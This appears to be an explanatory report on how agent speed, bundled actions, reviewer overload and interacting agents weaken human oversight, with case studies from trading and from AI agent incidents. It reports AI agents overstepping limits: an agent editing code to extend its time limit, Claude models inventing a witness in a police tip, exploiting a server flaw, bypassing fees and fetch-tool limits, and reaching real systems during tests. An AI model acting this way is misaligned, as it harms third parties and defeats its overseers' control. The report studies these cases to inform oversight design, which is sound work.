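# How speed, multi-step actions and interacting agents weaken human oversight of AI agents

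## What human oversight of an AI agent requires

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan a task, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat these steps until it finishes. Human oversight is people's ability to see what such a system is doing, understand it and intervene in time to change the outcome. Policymakers and companies often call this keeping a "human in the loop", and some laws require it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh argue that the phrase makes it sound as if putting a person somewhere in the workflow were enough.

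Human oversight often isn't enough, and the failure can be hard to spot because every procedure appears to be working. An agent may finish before anyone can react, or it may take a series of steps that each look acceptable but add up to something unacceptable. Several agents may also interact to produce an outcome that nobody set any of them to produce.

### The agent loop

An agent differs from a chatbot because it runs in a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it runs this loop.

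*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an everyday example. An employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans the steps (transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, pick a category, submit the claim) and starts on them. The employer's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. A fixed script would stop there with an error. Claude has no information about the cap in its context, so it may ask the employee whether to look up the expense policy on the shared drive. If the employee agrees, Claude reads the policy, revises the plan and continues.

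The model only produces output such as text. Software around it, known as the harness, turns that output into actions and feeds the results back in. The harness also contains rules, which might make the agent flag any expense over a hundred dollars or bar it from submitting anything without the employee's confirmation. Tools determine which actions the agent can take. Without access to the expense system, for example, Claude could read a receipt but not file it. What an overseer can see or stop therefore depends heavily on the harness, as Shi and DiFranzo argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026). If the harness is badly arranged, even a very good model can carry out an irreversible step before the checkpoint meant to catch it.

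The employee in this example lets the agent decide how to pursue the goal as well as do the work, which Passi and Singh call delegating discretion. Their example of how this goes wrong is the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI built in 2024 to automate research. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Anyone who looked only at the final result would have had no reason to suspect this, so overseeing an agent requires checking how it reached the result as well as the result itself.

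### Three arrangements and what they need

A person can oversee an agent before, during or after its actions. Under prior approval, the agent pauses before each action until a person approves or rejects it. Under live supervision, the agent runs freely while a person watches and can interrupt. Under review afterwards, a person examines the output and the record once the work has ended. Many products combine these methods. Users can also set limits and give instructions before a run begins, which Passi and Singh call steering, but someone still has to check whether the agent stayed within the limits.

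All three arrangements depend on the same four things: visibility, understanding, authority and enough time. The list is close to the one Passi and Singh give, which is observation, knowledge, control and timely intervention. For the expense agent, the four come out like this:

| | Visibility | Understanding | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The request shows the exact claim | The employee can tell whether the claim fits the policy | A "no" blocks the claim | The agent waits for the answer |
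| Live supervision | The screen shows each step as it happens | The employee can tell a mistake from a detour | The stop button really halts the agent | The mistake unfolds more slowly than the employee reacts |
| Review afterwards | The record is complete | The reviewer can work out why the agent did what it did | Someone can reverse the payment | The payment is still reversible when the review takes place |

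None of the four can replace another. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

Builders document visibility better than the other requirements of oversight. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers, for descriptions of particular controls. Of these, 37 clearly described records of what the agent did, 6 clearly described where checkpoints were placed, and 2 clearly described some means of recovery. They chose documents rich in technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and a control that nobody describes in public may still exist. Even so, an outsider can much more easily learn how an agent's actions are logged than how anyone would stop or undo them.

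But a log alone does not let an overseer understand what the agents did. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log ran to 7,230 words. At a typical adult reading speed of 240 words a minute, an overseer would need half an hour to read the log and check one answer.

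Even a reviewer who has enough time can miss an important error. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reconstructed the procedure, and only someone who knew the field's methods could see why it was wrong.

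Authority means that the overseer's decision has an effect. Shi and DiFranzo describe two cases where it is missing. In one, a validator can inspect the finished work but cannot stop its deployment. In the other, a rollback restores a code repository, but a message the agent sent stays public. Authority can also lapse with time, because a checkpoint reached after a payment has gone out can record the overseer's consent but cannot stop the payment.

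Approval before each action seems to give the person plenty of time, because the agent waits. But it also demands their attention, and users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Anthropic responded with Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and approves a whole plan in advance. This is sensible for many tasks, but the user then judges the strategy rather than each action. For other tasks, waiting defeats the purpose. *Agency in humans and AI* (2026) notes that a driverless car has to avoid a collision in a split second, with no chance to consult a human controller.

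The best evidence of how users oversee agents in practice comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks for approval of each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones (a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping). Anthropic plausibly interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. However, the data don't include the interruptions that users should have made but didn't.

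### Oversight blind spots

An oversight blind spot is a kind of harm that an oversight arrangement cannot catch even when everyone follows its procedures. If a reviewer misses a fraudulent claim because they skipped the log, the cause is carelessness rather than a blind spot, since the arrangement could have caught the claim. Finding a blind spot means asking which harms a diligent reviewer would still miss after following every step of the procedure.

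A rule that flags any expense over 100 dollars would miss thirty claims of 95 dollars each, which total 2,850 dollars. Telling the reviewer to check flagged claims more carefully would not help, because none of these claims would be flagged.

*Temporal acceleration* means that agents act so fast that a person has no time to notice, understand and respond before the harm is complete. Suppose the expense agent files forty claims a minute, the company's system pays each one at once, and the employee needs two minutes to realise that something is wrong and press stop. Eighty payments go out before the agent stops, even though the employee could see every claim, knew the policy and had a working stop button. At a tenth of the speed, only eight payments would have gone out in those two minutes.

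In *action bundling*, a person approves many actions at once or one by one, and nobody judges their combined effect. The person overseeing the agent therefore lacks understanding of what it is doing overall. For example, a person could have approved each of the thirty small claims individually, with full information and plenty of time, without ever asking what the trip cost in total. Approving one plan for the whole trip has the opposite weakness, because the employee judges the overall intention but not the particular actions the agent later takes to carry it out.

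*Emergent coordination* is joint behaviour that arises when agents interact, without anyone having designed or instructed it. Overseers lose visibility first, because each watches one agent and the pattern exists only across all of them. For example, a company's finance department might run an agent that checks expense claims, while employees' agents resubmit rejected claims under different categories until one passes. After a month, most of the company's restaurant bills might be filed as "client meetings", yet each agent's log would show only ordinary retries. If the agents belong to different companies, overseers also lose authority, since no single overseer can halt or change all of them.

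These descriptive labels are not standard terms, and researchers have mostly studied the three problems separately under other names. Reid and colleagues write that oversight designed for human-paced escalation becomes "saturated" when agents work at machine speed. Their term covers both speed and volume, but it is useful to distinguish the two because enough slow agents can also overwhelm their reviewers. *SciTrace* (2026), a study of agents for scientific research, uses "compositional risk" for steps that are harmless individually but harmful in sequence, and *G-CARB* (2026) uses "compositional harm".

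"Emergent behaviour" is the usual term for what interacting agents do without instruction, and it predates today's AI agents. The behaviour it describes can be harmless. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), for example, applies the term to two simulated agents that both head for the same coin although one has four more steps to go.

### How widely agents now act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to produce, says that agents pose heightened risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. How much that matters depends on how many agents change things in the world rather than only look things up or give advice.

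For *How are AI agents used?*, a study at the UK AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to software. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. Among tools released by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

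"Use" here means downloads. Only 36% of published tools were action tools, but they make up the larger share of use because people download them more. Downloads measure installations, not how often agents then called the tools. Stein could match download figures to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers that host the tools, and he cautions that the numbers may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The figures are good evidence of a shift from reading to acting, but weak evidence of how much agents act. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as systems administration. Tools that can execute payments are the conspicuous exception, and the number of servers with them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

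Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 calls made through its public interface for developers. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This is fairly reassuring, though 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 calls. Humans appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not always see what its customers had built around the model. The bigger limitation is that the study examined each call in isolation and could not reconstruct how calls combined into longer sequences. The percentages would therefore not reveal harm caused by a series of steps that were each reversible and supervised.

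Agents have also taken on longer jobs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 80.6% of users of its agent Codex had made at least one request that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70.2% had made one that would take more than an hour. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) reports that Codex had over 5 million weekly users by then, a fifth of them knowledge workers. Inside OpenAI, the heaviest 1% of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, across several agents at once. Someone who spent an eight-hour day only supervising that work would have less than eight minutes for each hour of it.

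Systems in which agents interact with other agents are less common. Reid and colleagues describe the situation in mid-2026, drawing on talks with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and startups. They found that many organisations had several agents but few had deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding, where a lead agent hands parts of a job to worker agents that run in parallel. Agents that haven't been deliberately connected can still interact through a shared document, calendar or codebase.

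## When agents act faster than people can respond

A fast system can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to notice and stop a mistake. Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, traces this point to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose work on feedback showed that control gets worse as the controller's response lags. Rohde argues that courts, regulators and auditors have always assumed they would have time to correct what went wrong, and that agents act too fast to allow it. His argument is conceptual, and he gives no data on how much time overseers need or get. Both can be estimated, however, for some well-documented failures.

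### The response-time inequality

An overseer can prevent a harm only if:

*time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible*

The time people take to respond and the time they have to respond are both measured from when the system first does something wrong. Detection ends when a person notices that something is wrong, so an alarm that nobody reads doesn't count. Understanding ends when that person knows enough to tell which response would help. The decision ends when someone with authority has chosen a response, and it includes any time spent finding that person. Acting ends when the system has stopped, along with any actions already under way. The time available runs out when nobody can undo the damage with reasonable effort or expense.

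Suppose an expense agent starts filing wrong claims at 2 p.m., and the company pays all the day's claims in one batch at 6 p.m. An employee notices after an hour, takes ten minutes to work out what happened and five to decide what to do, and then cancels the claims in one minute. The response takes 76 of the 240 minutes available, so the company loses nothing. If the company instead pays each claim the moment it arrives, the employee has about a second to stop the first payment, which is too little time even for someone watching the screen constantly.

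When harm builds up gradually, a late response can still limit it. The total loss is roughly the loss per minute multiplied by the response time, so the time an overseer has is the largest tolerable loss divided by the loss per minute. If wrong claims cost 400 dollars a minute and the company can absorb 2,000 dollars, the employee has five minutes to respond.

Because the left side is a sum, one slow step is enough to break the inequality. A company that cuts its detection time from an hour to a minute gains little if it then takes a day to find someone who is allowed to stop the agent. The right side often depends more on what the agent does than on how quickly it works. An agent might spend ten minutes planning and then delete a database with a single command. Agents built on language models usually take seconds per step, which is slow compared with trading software. They can still do harm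 before people respond if a step is irreversible, if a script repeats a step thousands of times, or if many agents work in parallel.

The inequality matters for live supervision and for review afterwards, but not for approval before each action, where the agent waits.

### Knight Capital and the flash crash

The best-documented case of software acting faster than its overseers could respond is that of Knight Capital, a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software malfunctioned for 45 minutes and made trades that cost the firm more than 460 million dollars. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

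Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A few days before 1 August, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and never retested the function. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the flag switched on the old function, which kept sending out small orders even after the customers' orders were complete. It produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or almost 1,500 trades a second.

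Knight lost an average of about 10 million dollars a minute, though not at a steady rate, because the losses came from holding and getting rid of the unwanted shares. Ten months earlier, the firm had lost nearly 7.5 million dollars because of a different software error. If we take that as a loss it could absorb, then at that average rate its staff had about 44 seconds to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and stop the system.

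Knight's senior staff quickly detected the problem when they saw a large volume of positions building up in an internal account at the market open. They took much longer to understand it, because the account mixed positions from several sources, and the monitoring screen lagged under heavy trading and did not display the account's limit. They were also slow to decide what to do. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so staff tried to repair it while it was trading. They then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which caused those servers to run the old function too.

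The account had a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. At the average pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. No person could have responded in time, and Knight had not set up anything to stop trading automatically at the limit.

However, the firm had already had more time to catch the error before the disastrous trades began. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that monitoring these messages or having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the accident. The part of the failure that was easiest to prevent happened slowly enough for people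 to respond, although Knight is often cited as an example of machines being too fast for them.

Governance writers also cite the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and then largely recovered, all within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9%. US regulators later put much of the blame on a program that an investment firm was using to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The firm had set the program to sell at a rate equal to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Prices began to recover after a market circuit breaker automatically paused futures trading for five seconds.

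Others have disputed how much that one program contributed. But the case is useful because the main difficulty was understanding why prices were falling. Anyone with a trading screen could see the fall, but traders had only a few minutes to work out the cause, while regulators needed nearly five months to publish their explanation.

In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim lists flash crashes among the signs that human oversight "is already failing". Kazim co-founded a company that works on AI governance, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. His examples are also limited evidence about AI agents, because Knight's router and the 2010 selling program were conventional trading software that followed fixed rules and did not use an AI model to plan or choose actions. They show that software can act too fast for people to respond in time, but establishing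 whether this is happening to overseers of AI agents requires evidence from agents.

### How long it takes to notice what an agent did

In the cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the delays lasted weeks or months. On 18 July, during an automated test, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out, and one of the pages was about the murder and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

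CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police had not known about it until then, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). When they checked the website's records, they found that the tip was marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

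The 81 days include any time Anthropic spent investigating and reporting after it detected the tip, so detection may have taken much less time. But nobody caught the tip as it went out. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October came from a review of old transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. The review began in July with cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic later widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

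The Philadelphia tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The company sorts them into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a token or fee requirement to get data, and using link-shortening services to get past a webpage-fetching tool's limits. The server belonged to a university, and in one data case Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around obstacles instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

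Detecting an agent's action too late to undo it can still help prevent a repeat. In *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, Cross (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice environments failed to load. They did so in May and again in August, before anyone had made the behaviour public. Noticing the May forms promptly might have prevented the August ones.

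Cross also reports that a White House task force responded by demanding that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately. Immediate disclosure would shorten the time between a company's discovery and its report, but not the time it takes to discover the behaviour, which can be longer.

The longest delay, about seven months, came in a more serious case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One of the incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set that contained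 this incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

These cases are good evidence that an agent can affect the outside world for months without its developer noticing, but poor evidence of how long detection usually takes. As Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents in its October report, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. A review of old transcripts also mostly turns up what live oversight missed. If an engineer sees an agent filling in the wrong form and stops it within ten seconds, the case is unlikely to appear in a report like this one. All of these incidents came from testing or internal use. A company whose customers run its agents may see less of what the agents do, or it may find out about problems sooner because someone complains.

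### Too fast, or nobody watching

A simple way to tell whether speed caused a failure is to imagine the same system running at a tenth of the pace. Speed clearly mattered at Knight. At a tenth of the pace, the firm would have lost about 46 million dollars in 45 minutes, and its staff would have had more than seven minutes, instead of 44 seconds, before losses reached 7.5 million. But if Claude Haiku 4.5 had taken ten times as long to fill in the police form, the tip would still have reached the website on 18 July, and Anthropic would still have told the police in October.

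| Case | Time in which a response could have helped | What happened in that time | Would a slower system have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, before the market opened | 89 minutes after the first email | Nobody acted on the emails | No |
| Knight, after the market opened | About 44 seconds to keep the loss under 7.5 million dollars | Staff needed 45 minutes to stop the orders | Yes |
| Flash crash | A few minutes | An automatic pause took effect | Yes |
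| Philadelphia tip | Until an investigator followed it up | A spam filter or reviewer caught it; Anthropic told the police after 81 days | No |
| Intrusion of January 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic found it about seven months later | Probably not |

In the AI cases so far, people seem to have failed to watch the agent. None of the public accounts of Anthropic's incidents describes a person who was watching, saw the mistake and reacted too late. The clear examples of people reacting too slowly come from older trading software. Temporal acceleration may still be harmful with AI agents, but the evidence for this is still mostly an analogy with that software.

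The Philadelphia case also shows that the answer can depend on which harm an overseer wants to prevent. The model sent the form in a single action, so to stop it, somebody would have had to be reading the model's text as it was written and step in within a few seconds at most. The more serious harm was that detectives might waste time on an invented witness, or that a family might hear of a false lead. Somebody who looked at the record that afternoon could probably have prevented both by phoning the police.

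These two problems need different remedies. If nobody is watching, assigning someone to check the records daily may be enough, but if the system is too fast, a more attentive person makes no difference and an automatic control has to intervene first. Knight needed someone to check its inbox and an automatic control on its router. Speed can also lead to inattention, since people are likely to stop watching a system that produces more activity than they can follow.

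Anthropic has chosen automatic intervention for its own tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and suspicious. The classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This changes the order of the steps in the inequality. Software detects the problem and stops the agent within the short time available, and a person can then take as long as necessary to understand it.

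The arrangement works only for behaviour that the classifier recognises. Anthropic says its new tooling blocked every case in the October report, according to Rijo, but the company already knew about those cases. It evidently wants stronger evidence, because it has switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that the monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

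### Older machines that people cannot supervise in real time

Machines have long acted faster than people can respond. When a car's wheel starts to lock, anti-lock brakes release and reapply the brake many times a second. The driver can't approve each release, yet nobody considers this a failure of oversight. Trading systems have also acted faster than traders for decades. If the response-time inequality shows that oversight of AI agents is inadequate, it seems to show the same for these machines.

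The usual reply is that older machines have a narrow range of actions, which their designers know in advance. Anti-lock brakes measure wheel speed and adjust the brake pressure, and can do little else. Engineers can test them on ice, gravel and wet roads before the car goes on sale, and if the electronics fail, the ordinary brakes still work. People understood the problem and decided on the response years before the wheel locked, so the machine only has to detect the locked wheel and act.

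Rohde cites the "law of requisite variety", a principle from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby. Roughly, a controller needs a range of responses that matches the range of disturbances it faces. Rohde applies the law to speed as well, but Ashby's original point about variety is more useful for this objection. Fast machines are manageable when there are few things they can do wrong, because designers can prepare a response to each.

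The reply applies less well to trading software than to brakes. Trading software has a narrow range of actions, since it only buys and sells, but Knight's managers still failed to foresee how it could go wrong. When the firm reviewed its safety controls, it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had earlier lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk was accidentally using test data to generate prices. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

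It does make a general safeguard much easier to build. The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. This check would have exposed the fault even if nobody knew the old code existed, because the software was trading far more shares than customers had ordered. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have safeguards of this general kind, including controls to block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits, and Knight was punished for breaking it. Trading is a weak precedent for letting fast systems run freely, because regulators allowed the speed on condition that firms built automatic limits around it.

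Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act assumes that developers can set meaningful bounds on a system when they deploy it and that its risks then stay fairly stable. They think this assumption is workable for many conventional AI systems but not for agents, which plan and adapt as they go. Agents are also harder to limit in this way because many of them can do a wide range of tasks.

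In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. A later version, which ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. All of this happened slowly enough for people to follow, and the losses were small. But it is hard to imagine a designer listing these failures in advance, as a brake engineer can list "the wheel locks on ice". A spending limit would have capped the loss on the PlayStation, but not prevented the attempts to contact the security team.

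The instructions in the Philadelphia test had the same weakness. They barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive. Bot Mutiny reports that they did not rule out submitting forms. Forms are easy to add to the list now, but a web browser gives an agent access to millions of sites, and an action that is harmless on one may be serious on another. Filling in a form might mean signing up for a newsletter or reporting that someone witnessed a murder. No single quantity, such as the number of shares sold, would show that something had gone wrong.

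The reply to the objection is therefore strongest for agents with broad tools and weak for agents with narrow ones. Developers can choose how broad an agent's tools are. An expense agent that can only file claims, up to a daily total, is fairly similar to an anti-lock brake, and its designers can test most of what it might do. But these limits make the agent less useful, since people use agents largely for work whose steps they don't want to specify. The agent in Philadelphia was near the other extreme, since it acted on random webpages and could invent its own tasks.

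## When there is more to review than people can examine

Slow agents can also take more actions than people can review if there are enough of them. Suppose a company runs 20 agents that each act once every two minutes. A reviewer who needs a minute for each action could easily keep up with one agent. But together the agents take 600 actions an hour, and the reviewer can examine only 60 of them, or a tenth.

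This is oversight saturation, in which agents produce more decisions than their reviewers can properly examine. In principle, the simple solution is to hire more reviewers. That would not solve the problem of speed, because no number of extra staff could have stopped Knight Capital's router before its account passed its limit. Ten people could examine all 600 actions, but they might cost more than the 20 agents save, so the company has a reason not to hire them.

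If the agents run freely, nobody examines the other 540 actions, and a reviewer who picks actions at random has a one in ten chance of seeing any particular harmful one. If the agents have to wait for approval, nothing goes ahead without a decision, but the 20 agents share 60 approvals an hour, so each completes three actions instead of 30. To keep them all working at full pace, the reviewer would have to decide every six seconds. Requiring approval therefore gives the reviewer a strong incentive to approve actions without reading them.

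### How much work agents produce

Real agents produce enough work for this to matter. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026) summarises a study in which Microsoft researchers and others examined one week's use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in June 2026. The sample contained 13.5 million sessions and 774.7 million tool uses, or about 57 per session. Checking every tool use in an average session would take almost an hour at a minute each. A reviewer could safely skip some, such as file reads, but someone would have to decide which ones.

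Agents are also more active than people who use the same systems. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) measured a research computing cluster where agents made up 19.5% of users but submitted 55.8% of jobs, about five times as many jobs per user as people submitted.

The amount of agent work that one person starts in a day varies widely. OpenAI's heaviest users run more than 60 hours of it a day, but *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median employee there had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. During the preceding week, 28.6% of users at OpenAI had at least five agents running at once at some point. About two thirds of Codex users outside the company never ran two at once. OpenAI doesn't limit how much its staff use AI, so they are a better guide to where agent use might go than to how most people work now.

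*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Anthropic's agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour that employees worked. It estimates that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Reviewing that output also requires checking whether its claims are true.

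Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, reports that "meta work", such as building monitors and checking output, rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic's agent sessions in six months. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users say they feel mentally fried from supervising several agents at once.

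Anthropic describes human attention as the bottleneck, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems that people have more to review than they can examine. Neely points out that measuring delay by the clock includes the hours after a person has gone home for the night. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not address whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits until morning for a person's answer is behaving as oversight requires.

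People can also avoid saturation by delegating less. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks when working on production software. One said an agent typically ran for a "few dozen seconds to a minute". The developers allowed longer runs mainly for prototypes, where mistakes matter less.

### Why reviewers miss things they have time to examine

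The estimate of 60 actions an hour assumes that the reviewer stays alert and knows what to look for. People who supervise automated systems often don't. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes operators worse at the job it leaves them. They have to take over when the system fails, but because it usually works, they get little practice and lose track of what it is doing, and this problem grows as the system does more.

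Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), summarising it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on research into automation bias, approval fatigue and loss of skill, which all make reviewers less reliable, but over different periods.

Automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system even when it is wrong, can affect even a reviewer's first decision. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues. People using an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to warn them about, while people without an aid missed only 3%. The aid's users evidently took the absence of a warning as a sign that all was well. Someone who reads an agent's favorable summary of its work could easily make the same mistake.

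Approval fatigue sets in over minutes or hours, as reviewers who face many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. In the late 1940s, Norman Mackworth found a similar decline when he asked people to watch for rare signals, with accuracy falling steeply within half an hour. People also check automation too little when other tasks compete for their attention, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey cited in *The supervision paradox*. A person who runs five agents while answering email has to divide their attention in this way.

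Loss of skill is slower, and a break does not reverse it. People who stop doing a task gradually become worse at judging whether someone else has done it well, and newcomers may never learn to judge it. A researcher who had always left analyses to agents might not have recognised the shortcut with the single fruit fly that Passi and Singh describe.

Passi and Singh also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the unreliable agent safer. Suppose a reviewer examines 60 actions an hour. If one action in 20 is wrong, the reviewer sees three mistakes an hour, stays alert and catches 90% of them, so about one mistake gets through every three hours. If only one action in 6,000 is wrong, the reviewer may well miss it, but even if they catch nothing, only one mistake gets through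 every 100 hours. Complacency is a serious problem mainly when the reliable agent's rare mistakes are much worse than the unreliable agent's common ones.

Tired reviewers could also affect how agents behave. Developers often use people's reactions, including their approvals, to train and evaluate systems. If tired reviewers approve any work with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training could reward agents for producing such summaries, which would make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but do not show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

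Their paper is a position paper that borrows much of its evidence from other uses of AI. One study they cite measured brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite different from approving an agent's commands. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they have to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. The best evidence on whether they can comes from people who have used agents for a long time.

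Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records would help, but they reject another objection, that these would solve the problem, because users rarely read explanations in detail and explanations can be wrong. Their reply is particularly strong when reviewers have more requests than they can examine, since a reviewer with six seconds for each request has no time to read even a good explanation.

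Keeping an overloaded reviewer in place can even do harm, because the record will show that a person approved every action. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, sending them more actions to check could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this possibility with a simple model. A software guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, allows actions that score below a chosen threshold, and escalates the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold makes the guard escalate more actions.

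The model gives the reviewer's reliability, *r*, as the probability of catching a dangerous action after *l* escalations:

*r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))*

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of actions they can review before they begin to tire. The slope, which Turan sets at 0.02, is the reliability they lose with each further review. The minimum, *r_min*, is 0.2, so even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

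When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 reaches the 50th escalation, they are 25 reviews past capacity. Their reliability is then 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, so a dangerous action has a 50% chance of getting through. By the 65th escalation, reliability has fallen to its minimum of 0.2, and four out of five dangerous actions get through.

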